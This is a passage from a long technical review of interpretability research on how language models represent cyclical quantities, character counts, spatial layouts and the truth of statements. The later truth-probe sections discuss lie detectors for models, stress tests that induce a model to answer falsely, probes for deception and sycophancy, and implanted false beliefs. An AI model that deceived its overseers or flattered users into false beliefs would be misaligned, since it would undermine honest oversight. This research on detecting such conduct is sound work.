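Some properties are cyclical, so they don't fit naturally on a straight line. Sunday comes just before Monday, but a line running from Monday to Sunday would put them at opposite ends. Longitude likewise puts Fiji and Samoa near opposite ends of its scale, although they are close together in the Pacific. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange both the days of the week and the months in circles.

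The researchers found the circles using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large set of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways, then tested whether each group was irreducible. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, but a circle is not, because a point's position on one axis leaves only two possibilities on the other. The circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, on a score that combined tests for both kinds of split. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret, so it's unclear how common irreducible features with several dimensions are.

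Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of the weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

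In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested that if a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found something like this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) reproduced these shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but came to the opposite conclusion. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. They also gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02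 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. The evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is weaker evidence about years or distances, since weekdays have only seven values, as they acknowledge.

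### Counting the characters in a line

The clearest case of a linear probe working well on a curved representation involves counting the characters in a line of text. Some documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model continuing one has to track how many characters it has used since the last line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

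A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation among these averages.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would work poorly. If 150 counts lay along one line, the gaps between neighbours would have to be large enough to stand out from noise, so the highest counts would need very large activations. Transformers also rescale activations between layers, which would squeeze those high counts together. A curve can keep all the points at a similar distance from the centre and still separate neighbours.

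The other reason is that curves let an attention head compare the count with the line width. A head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, this would give their product, which grows steadily and has no peak when the line is nearly full. If they are positions on curves, the head can rotate one curve so that the result is largest when the count is slightly below the width. The researchers found heads that do this.

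They also tested the curve by intervening on a prompt where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit on the line. They replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

The number of dimensions seems to depend on how many values a model has to tell apart. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, decoded the number of sentences since the last language switch in documents that alternate between English and German. As the number of possible values rose from 3 to 51, the dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation between averages rose from about two to four.

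### What "linear" means for a continuous property

Researchers disagree about whether these curves count against the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues count the weekday circle as a counterexample to the claim that every feature is a direction. This claim is usually called the strong version, a name that comes from *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024).

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) also treats curvature as a problem for the hypothesis. The researchers gave Llama-3.2 long series of random numbers and studied how it represents the average it infers from them. The activations for different averages formed a curve. A probe fitted to tell an average of 300 from one of 350 did worse on pairs of averages further from those two. When the researchers moved activations in a straight line from those for 300 towards those for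 700, the model's predictions at the halfway point were much too spread out. They conclude that "globally linear representations are often inadequate abstractions".

The result about probes is weaker evidence than the one about pushing, because a probe that works only locally doesn't rule out another that works everywhere. In the toy example, the step from 1960 to 1970 fails on later years, but another direction works for all five. Sarfati and colleagues also describe their curve as linearly represented, because a family of linear probes can read it piece by piece.

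Olah replies in Anthropic's 2024 note that the usual definition combines two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that a model represents several features by adding their vectors and a stronger feature by lengthening its vector. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, and a curve is compatible with it. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction, and Yao and colleagues likewise find the circles compatible with linearity if the claim concerns a plane instead of a single direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, also distinguish features that are linearly embedded in activations from features that a linear formula can decode.

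Much of the dispute is therefore about the word. The findings do bear differently on the separate claims:

| Claim | Weekdays | Character count | Release year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single weighted sum puts the values in order | False within the circle's plane | True | Approximately true |
| The values lie along one straight line | False | False | Probably false, if the Manifold Probe's independence assumption is roughly right |
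| The property occupies a few dimensions and adds to the rest of the activation | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out; the Manifold Probe assumes it |

The weekdays disprove the strong version, because models use the circle and no single direction can replace it. The count is a less decisive counterexample. Gurnee and colleagues show that ten one-dimensional features, each active over its own range of counts, closely approximate the curve, so a defender could say that the model has ten directions instead of one curve.

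The claim about addition has some direct support. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the weekday at the end of ordinary web text, the preceding words mostly shifted the representations of all seven days by the same amount, leaving their arrangement intact. Zhang and Marin-Llobet tracked a second quantity in their documents, the number of sentences since the last change of topic. The interaction between the two quantities accounted for 10% of the variation between average activations. Sampling noise would have produced about 5% even if the quantities simply added, so the addition was close but not exact.

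## Reading spatial relations from descriptions of scenes

The last two sections covered places and dates, which a model learns in training. The location of Paris doesn't change from one text to the next, so a model can store it once and look it up whenever the name appears. But "The cup is above the table" describes a layout that may exist only in that sentence. If activations represent this layout, the model must have built it while reading and attached each position to the right object.

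This is hard to test because, as with the questions about electoral wards, a probe can often identify the relation from a single word, such as "above".

### Six relations as vectors

Tehenan and colleagues (2025) looked for spatial layouts in the activations of a small Llama-3.2 model. Their sentences placed 61 kinds of object in six relations: left, right, above, below, in front and behind. They fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the activations and compared the vectors for the different relations.

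If the model places objects in an ordinary three-dimensional space, reversing the vector for a relation such as "left" should give the vector for its opposite, "right". Adding the vectors for two relations, such as "above" and "left", should give the vector for the combined relation, "above and left".

The test uses the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. Tehenan and colleagues computed it in the full activation space, and again after projecting the vectors onto three axes fitted to them. At layer 24 they found:

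| Comparison | Full space | Three fitted axes |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.96 | above 0.97 |
| Above and below | 0.45 | above 0.97 |
| In front and behind | 0.11 | above 0.97 |
| Two-part relations and the sum of their parts (mean) | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The paper reports positive scores for opposites, although exactly opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. The scores make sense only if each is the cosine between one vector and the negative of the other, so that 1 means perfect opposition. The paper is also inconsistent about the model's size and number of layers. The two small Llama-3.2 models are a 1-billion-parameter model with 16 layers and a 3-billion-parameter model with 28, so a result from layer 24 must come from the larger one.

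A made-up example shows how a sum can match so well on three axes and so poorly overall. If the axes are right, up and front, then "left" is (−1, 0, 0), "above" is (0, 1, 0) and their sum is (−1, 1, 0). If the measured vector for "above and left" is (−0.9, 1.1, 0.1), its cosine with the sum is 0.99. If the measured vector also has an entry of 3.2 along a fourth direction, outside these three axes, the cosine falls to 0.40, because only about a sixth of the vector's squared length lies in the space where the addition rule holds.

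### How much the projection contributes

Fitting axes to a handful of vectors can by itself produce much of the neatness in the projected scores, so they are weaker evidence for a three-dimensional layout than they seem. Suppose that "in front" is (10, 9) and "behind" is (−10, 9). They are nearly at right angles, with an opposition score of only 0.10. A single axis fitted to them will follow the first entry, which accounts for more of their length. On that axis they become 10 and −10, and their opposition score rises to 1, the maximum.

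The same thing could happen to all six relations. If the vectors have length 1 and the three pairs are at right angles to one another, each pair has two natural axes, one for the difference between its vectors and one for what they share. For a pair with opposition score s, the difference axis captures 1 + s of the pair's total squared length and the shared axis captures 1 − s. With the scores from layer 24, the difference axes capture 1.96, 1.45 and 1.11, and the shared axes 0.04, 0.55 and 0.89. The three axes that capture the most are therefore the difference axes, and projecting onto them gives every pair a score of 1, including the one that started at 0.11.

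So the scores above 0.97 add almost nothing to the scores in the full space. The full-space scores strongly support opposition between left and right, partly support it between above and below, and hardly support it between in front and behind.

The result for two-part relations is harder to dismiss. If the axes were fitted only to the six simple relations, the vector for "above and left" could point anywhere, and a random vector in three dimensions has a 1 in 200 chance of matching a given direction with a cosine of 0.99 or more. But a sentence with this relation contains both words, so its activation could satisfy the addition rule by merely mixing the vectors for "above" and "left", without representing a layout. A better test would imply the relation without stating it. For example, "The lamp is directly above the book, and the book is directly left of the cup" implies that the lamp is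 above and to the left of the cup.

Another remedy is to measure how much the words alone predict. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) asked text-only models to write programs that draw simple pictures, and probed their activations for the layout before the models began writing. A baseline that used only the words of the prompt, weighted by rarity, already predicted part of the layout. The activations raised R² by 0.164 on average. They conclude that the models have a coarse plan before drawing, but that it reflects only the layout the prompt implies. The same comparison for the six relations would show how much of their geometry the relation words alone don't predict.

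### Opposites in a model's answers

Earlier evidence that language models relate spatial words to one another came from prompting rather than probing. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed models small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a word for the 1's position, such as "left" or "top". After 20 examples, GPT-3 named the position in a new grid correctly 45% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing among the six spatial words. The much smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing.

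Such grids might have been in GPT-3's training data, so Patel and Pavlick also swapped the labels in each pair, calling the left side "right" and so on. Accuracy barely changed, at 44%. When they assigned the words to positions at random, accuracy fell to 16%. GPT-3 could therefore learn a false labelling about as well as the true one, as long as the labelling preserved the relations between the words.

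In the harder version, the examples left out some of the words, and GPT-3 had to work out where they belonged. It got 28% right with the true labels, 27% with the swapped ones and 13% with random ones. This is modest evidence that GPT-3, now a very old model, represented the words as a system in which the position of "left" determines that of "right". The evidence also concerns the meanings of words, which a model learns in training. A model could represent left and right as opposites and still fail to track which object is where.

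### Layouts that no single word gives away

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested something closer to a layout, using descriptions of rows and columns of three coloured shapes. A description might say that a row runs from left to right and then name a red circle, a blue square and a green triangle. Other descriptions listed the shapes from right to left, so that the first shape was on the right. The model therefore has to combine the order of mention with the word "left" to work out a shape's position, because neither is enough alone.

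To isolate position, Song and colleagues took the activation for each shape and subtracted the average for all shapes of the same kind and colour. They then averaged the results for each position. In three text-only language models, these averages identified the positions of shapes in new scenes far better than averages computed from shuffled labels. The position information was also present when a question later mentioned two of the shapes. Projecting the difference between their activations onto the left-right axis showed which shape was to the left of the other. Axes at right angles to this one did little better than chance.

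These controls, which the 2025 experiment needed, provide good evidence that text-only models attach positions to objects, but they don't show that the positions form a line. In the plots, "middle" falls between "left" and "right", but this order can result simply from defining the axis as the vector for "right" minus the vector for "left". For example, if "left", "middle" and "right" were unrelated labels with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the axis would be (−1, 0, 1) and their projections would be −1, 0 and 1. Comparing the distances between the vectors would be more informative, because the two ends of a line are further from each other than from the middle, whereas unrelated labels are all equally far apart.

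To answer a question about a scene, a model needs to know which object the question asks about, as well as where the objects are. "Is the circle left or right of the square?" and "Is the square left or right of the circle?" concern the same layout but have opposite answers. Song and colleagues found a separate direction that marks which object the question asks about. Models often fail to make this distinction. Qwen3-8B answered 86% of the questions about synthetic scenes correctly from text, but it got both a question and its reverse right only 72% of the time. Two versions of Vicuna scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and never got both a question and its reverse right.

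*SpatialText* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from errors like these, that current language models do not build verifiable internal spatial models. It tests models on written descriptions of real rooms and finds that they fall back on common associations, such as a bed on the north side. Wrong answers alone can't establish this conclusion, because a model may represent a layout and then misread the question or fail to use that representation. The errors do show that even if a model represents the layout, the representation doesn't reliably predict its answers.

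### Left and right in models that see images

Models that take images as well as text give cleaner results, perhaps because they don't have to infer positions from sentences. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token for the language model. Each patch comes with its position in the picture.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to these tokens before the language model had processed them. Trained on just 90 images per type of scene, the probes identified almost perfectly which of three positions an object occupied. They also worked on patches of empty background, where their predictions formed strips in line with the nearest object. Cui and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main source of spatial information, and that the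 language model mostly adds its own when the encoder's signal is weak or missing. A left-right direction in a vision-language model may therefore have a different origin from one in a text-only model.

Vision language models carry information about an object's position in their activations for words. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed objects at the 16 positions of a four-by-four grid and asked questions such as "Is there a dog?". They took the activation for the object's name, subtracted that object's average over all positions, and then averaged the results over objects to get one vector for each position. In 11 models, the 16 vectors formed an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical axis.

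The objection from projection applies here too, because Kang and colleagues built each axis from differences between the same 16 vectors, and 16 vectors at right angles to one another would have produced a perfect grid. Their better evidence is that a linear formula restricted to three dimensions predicted at least about 85% of the variation among the vectors from the model's codes for image positions. For 16 unrelated vectors of equal length, three dimensions could capture only 20%. The activations for the words "left" and "right" also fell towards the matching sides of the grid, although the researchers had not used those words to build it.

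The vectors also affect answers. When Kang and colleagues changed an object's position vector to contradict the picture, the median model switched its preferred answer about 64% of the time, compared with 30% for random changes of the same size. Song and colleagues made a similar swap, which at the most effective layer reversed 75% to 94% of answers about images and 46% to 65% of text-only models' answers about descriptions.

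Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads*, warn against choosing where to intervene based on what a probe can read. They instead patched attention heads one at a time, copying each head's output from a run on one image into a run on the same scene with the two objects swapped. In Ministral3-3B, replacing the outputs of the seven most influential of the model's 832 heads with their averages removed more than 90% of its preference for the correct answer. However, those seven heads were not sufficient on their own. Across the three models tested, preserving more than half of the preference required leaving at least 71% of the heads intact.

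Six of Ministral's ten most influential heads were the same for all three axes (left and right, above and below, in front and behind). These shared heads probably help to compare positions or choose an answer, and are less likely to hold the map itself. No single head in the vision encoder had a noticeable effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cui and colleagues, because a signal spread over the whole picture would survive a change to any one head.

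Image models also have trouble with "in front" and "behind". Kang and colleagues found that moving an object's vector up or down in LLaVA-1.5 also changed the model's answers about depth, although their paper is inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "in front" or with "behind". *CueClash* (2026) reports a probe that reads an object's depth from the last token of its name with an R² of 0.88. But depth in those scenes correlates strongly with the object's row in the picture, and editing the activations could not separate the two.

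Pictures flatten depth, which would explain why these models confuse it with height. The small Llama model was not trained on pictures, so its score of 0.11 needs another explanation, possibly that the words are ambiguous. "Behind the car" can mean near its rear bumper or on the side farthest from the speaker, and a model that has learned both uses may have no single direction for them.

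## Reading the truth of a statement

A model that infers what a sentence describes may also represent whether the sentence is true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) defines truth as the factual correctness of a declarative sentence. For example, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false. This definition excludes several related ideas.

Truth differs from honesty, which is a match between what speakers say and what they believe. A person who sincerely thinks Denver is in Vietnam can say so without lying, but the statement is false. Truth also differs from answering correctly. "What country is Paris in? France" contains the right answer but is not a statement. If a user asks for a wrong answer and a model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the model has complied with the request, but the sentence is still false. Truth is also separate from confidence, because a model can be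 unsure of a true statement or sure of a false one.

### The first truth classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that representing truth helps a model predict text. For example, a writer may well follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" with something about the other planets.

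"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most of the false sentences were made by replacing a correct value with one from another row of a table, such as giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34. The paper trains a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations on five topics, then tests it on the sixth. At the best layer of Llama-2-7B, its accuracy averaged 83%, ranging from 69% for elements to 92% for cities. For an older model, OPT-6.7B, the best layer averaged 71%. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave an accuracy of 54%.

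The classifier had three hidden layers, so these results show that the activations contain information about truth, but not that this information lies along a direction. Many of the false sentences were also easy to spot. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the scores closely but pointed to examples such as a zebra that "uses flying for locomotion". When they fitted and tested the same kind of classifier on models' own answers to trivia questions, accuracy was only about 55% to 60%. However, they kept only questions that a model got right in about half of ten attempts, so its knowledge of those facts was unreliable and the low accuracy is not very surprising.

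### Contrast-consistent search

Labels create a problem for anyone who wants to learn what a model knows, since people can only label statements whose truth they know themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that finds a direction without labels. Contrast-consistent search relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

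1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻).
2. Record the activation for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the answer word.
3. Convert each activation to a probability of being true, p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
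4. Choose the weights θ and the constant b that minimise the average of this expression over all questions: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²
5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and choose "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first term of the expression penalizes inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, this term equals (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01. It would be 0 for a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the second term penalizes low confidence. The second term is 0.25 for that probe, but 0.04 for the pair 0.9 and 0.2.

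The expression treats true and false symmetrically, so it can't determine which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set. Across five models and ten datasets, the method's accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. For one model, UnifiedQA, beginning the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

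### What the consistency test can find

Many features other than truth also minimize the same expression. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can bring it to 0 using any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of every question that contains the letter z, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities for each question add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms are 0.

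The proof doesn't show that the method will find such a probe in practice, or that a linear probe could express it. So Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about whether film reviews were positive. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the method's accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance (50%). In many runs, the probe instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

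To satisfy the expression, the probe must score the "positive" version higher when the prompt ends in one word and the "negative" version higher when it ends in the other. A weighted sum can't compute that from separate directions for the two words, so the activations must already combine them.

In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the method recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is weaker evidence against the method than the "Banana" result. According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice's answers, so tracking them would help a model predict the text.

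Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent. They also cite a calculation that taking the main direction of variation between the paired activations works 97% to 98% as well, which suggests that the method's performance comes mostly from the pairs and that the consistency formula adds little. The method can still find truth if the pairs differ in little else, but then careful choice of data partly substitutes for labels.

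### Simple statements and two principal components

Marks and Tegmark took that care with labelled data. They wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements, each with a fixed template:

- "The city of [city] is in [country]", for cities with more than 500,000 people
- "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'"
- "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", for numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine

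Other sets contained negations of these statements, or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or". For the false city statements, the researchers drew wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also tested probes on messier statements from earlier work.

Marks and Tegmark mostly used the activation at the full stop, where earlier patching experiments had suggested that the model stores information about the whole statement. They first plotted these activations along their top two principal components, and true and false statements separated clearly in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Principal component analysis doesn't use the truth labels, so the labels can't have created the separation. But the separation is prominent partly because the experiment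 compared statements with the same template and topic, which have few other ways to differ.

The direction that separates true from false statements can differ between sets of statements. For the number comparisons, this depended on model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but the direction for "larger than" was the reverse of the one for "smaller than". In the 70-billion model, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both sets.

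Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties. A smaller model might represent something like "these two things are closely associated", which correlates with truth in some sets of statements and with falsehood in others. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models in one family.

A similar pattern seems to hold across layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in a later layer when they joined two claims. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also finds that the layer at which truth becomes readable depends on whether a statement requires only recall or several steps of reasoning.

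### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Plots can only suggest a shared direction, so Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to one set of statements and tested them on others. In the two larger models, probes fitted on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. This was true for logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search.

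The result is striking because "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "'nariz' means 'nose'" have almost nothing in common except that both are true. Fitting probes on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements probably helped. A "larger than" statement is true exactly when its first number is larger, so a probe fitted only on those statements could learn to detect the larger first number instead of truth. That doesn't work for "smaller than" statements, which are false when the first number is larger. On average, probes fitted on both sets did better on the other datasets than probes fitted on "larger than" alone.

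Marks and Tegmark got the 95% score using probes with no constant term, on data they had centred by subtracting the average activation. On a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, centring puts the threshold in roughly the right place. The score therefore shows that the direction transfers, but not that a fixed threshold would work for a single statement on its own.

*Social Priors* (2026) found similar results with a newer model, Qwen3-32B. It fitted one truth direction to that model and applied it unchanged inside 15 models, including fine-tuned ones. On 200 new statements, AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. But at a threshold that limited false positives to 1%, the direction typically caught only half of the items it should have, so a high AUROC does not guarantee a reliable detector.

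### Why logistic regression can miss the direction

Logistic regression looks for the weights that best separate the two classes, which may not point along the direction that carries truth. Suppose that truth moves an activation straight up the page, along (0, 1), and that how well known a city is moves it diagonally, along (1, 1). These directions are not at right angles. Six statements might have these activations:

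| How well known the city is | False statement | True statement |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−2, −3) | (−2, −1) |
| 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |

When plotted, the true statements form a diagonal stripe, and the false ones form a parallel stripe directly below it. The best boundary runs diagonally between the stripes, so logistic regression learns the weights (−1, 1), which are perpendicular to that boundary. These weights give every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1.

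These weights classify perfectly, but they don't match how an activation changes when a statement is true rather than false. Adding (−1, 1) to the false statement at (0, −1) gives (−1, 0), which represents a true statement about a less well-known city. The city changes too because the weights include a component along the other feature, which cancels that feature's effect on the classification.

The difference-of-means direction avoids this:

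θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. In the example, these are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so θ is (0, 2), which points straight up. Adding it to the false statement at (0, −1) gives (0, 1), the matching true statement. The drawback is that θ classifies only four of the six statements correctly, because fame also moves activations up and down the page.

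Marks and Tegmark therefore use two versions of the probe:

p(x) = σ(θᵀx) for new kinds of data

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x) for data like the training data

θᵀx is the same sum of products as θ·x. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activations vary together once each class's average has been subtracted. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the influence of directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. In the example, with a little noise added so that Σ has an inverse, the corrected weights point almost exactly along (−1, 1).

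Marks and Tegmark prove that the corrected probe and logistic regression find the same direction if both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance. Their method has the advantage of keeping the truth direction separate from the correction. The correction may not carry over to new data, where fame could vary differently or not at all, so they apply it only to held-out statements from the training set.

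In practice, neither logistic regression nor the difference of means is clearly better at reading truth. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Geometry of Truth* stated that the difference of means "generalizes better" than other methods, but the later version says only that it generalizes as well. The difference of means did worse than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter model and about equally well on the two larger models. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was among the most accurate methods, and the difference of means was reasonably accurate.

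The choice of method matters more for steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found that logistic regression detected deception better in Llama-3.1-8B, while the difference of means steered it better. The results were reversed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief.

### Truth and likely text

The most serious alternative explanation is that a truth probe measures how likely the text is. Models learn from text in which "Paris is in France" is far more common than "Paris is in Japan", so a direction that tracks likelihood would separate many true statements from false ones.

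Negation pulls the two apart. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B still considers "France" the most probable country, although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Cities, with "not" | −0.63 |
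| Spanish words | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, with "not" | −0.89 |

A probe that read only likelihood would do well on the first and third sets and worse than chance on the other two. Marks and Tegmark fitted such a probe to 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. It was accurate on the Spanish words, but worse than chance on some sets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes fitted on city statements and their negations together can't gain much from likelihood, because likelihood goes with truth in one half of the data and with falsehood in the other. Negation causes other difficulties for truth probes, but this comparison is good evidence that the model represents something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

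Servedio and colleagues addressed the same problem by making the false statements more plausible. They used the model to choose wrong answers that were about as probable under the model as the right ones, and often more probable. For Llama-2-7B, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, fitted on the original sentences, was 83% accurate on those and 74% accurate on the new ones. Accuracy for cities stayed at 89%, but accuracy for animals fell from 79% to 58%, so some of the original success with animals probably depended on the false statements being absurd.

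The most direct test is from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, and then examples of questions answered falsely. This made the model more likely to answer the next question falsely than truthfully. A probe fitted on statements about cities and Spanish words, and on the negations of those statements, still had an AUROC of 0.982.

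The same probe failed when truth conflicted with following instructions. In one example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. AUROC was 0.070, so the probe nearly always scored the answer that followed the instructions higher. The unfamiliar chat format can't fully explain this, because a version fitted on chats scored only 0.105. When von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions required wrong answers, the new probe scored 1.000 on both tests. Evidently there was a direction that separates truth from compliance, but training on the simple statements was not enough to find it.

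Likelihood may also affect how well probes can read truth. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, odd word order or translation, then fitted new probes to the altered versions. In general, the less likely the text was according to the model, the worse the probes separated true statements from false ones. They altered true and false statements alike, so this doesn't mean that the probes were reading likelihood. A simpler explanation is that a model extracts less meaning from garbled text. However, likelihood isn't the only factor, because translation lowered the probes' scores without making the text less likely.

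### True, commonly believed and verifiable

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't use their simple statements to distinguish truth from common belief or verifiability. For example, nearly everyone who knows the subject accepts that Denver is not in Vietnam, and anyone can check it. A direction that represented whether educated people would agree with a statement, rather than whether it is true, would have passed every test above.

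To separate truth from common belief, researchers need falsehoods that many people have believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black wrote such statements for *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). One example is the old theory that an invisible aether carries light waves. They scaled their probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters, the once-believed falsehoods scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. The original model's score was therefore about 0.38, well above the average for false statements.

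The direction seems to partly track belief. But these statements also differ in subject and wording from those used to set the scale, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related, such as coherence or likelihood.

Researchers can also give a model false beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes doing this by prompting or further training. Standard truth probes mostly scored the implanted facts like true statements. Probes built to expose the implanted facts could tell most of them from real ones, except for the most plausible. So a standard truth direction seems to follow what the model has absorbed, which is only as accurate as its training text.

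This leaves a mismatch between the labels, which describe the world, and the activations, which can reflect only what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model may have no basis for judging some statements, such as those about a person who never appeared in its training data. A two-class probe still classifies such statements as true or false.

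Verifiability is harder to test, because comparing verifiable truths with unverifiable ones requires labels for statements that nobody can check. Labeling predictions after the events have happened would not help much, because a model trained before the events would usually have no knowledge of them for a probe to read.

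## Negated statements as a test of truth directions

Inserting "not" into a simple statement reverses its truth value and leaves almost everything else the same. "The Earth doesn't orbit the sun" shares its topic and most of its words with "The Earth orbits the sun", but is false. A direction that tracks truth should separate the two, even if researchers fitted it only to statements without "not". The first truth classifiers failed this test, and researchers have learned a lot about how truth directions form by trying to explain why.

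### Probes that fail on negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30B, a model with 60 layers. They fitted it on plain statements about every topic but one, then tested it on plain and negated statements about the topic they had left out. In a second test, they added the plain statements about that topic to the training data, along with negated statements about another topic. Accuracy was as follows:

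| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
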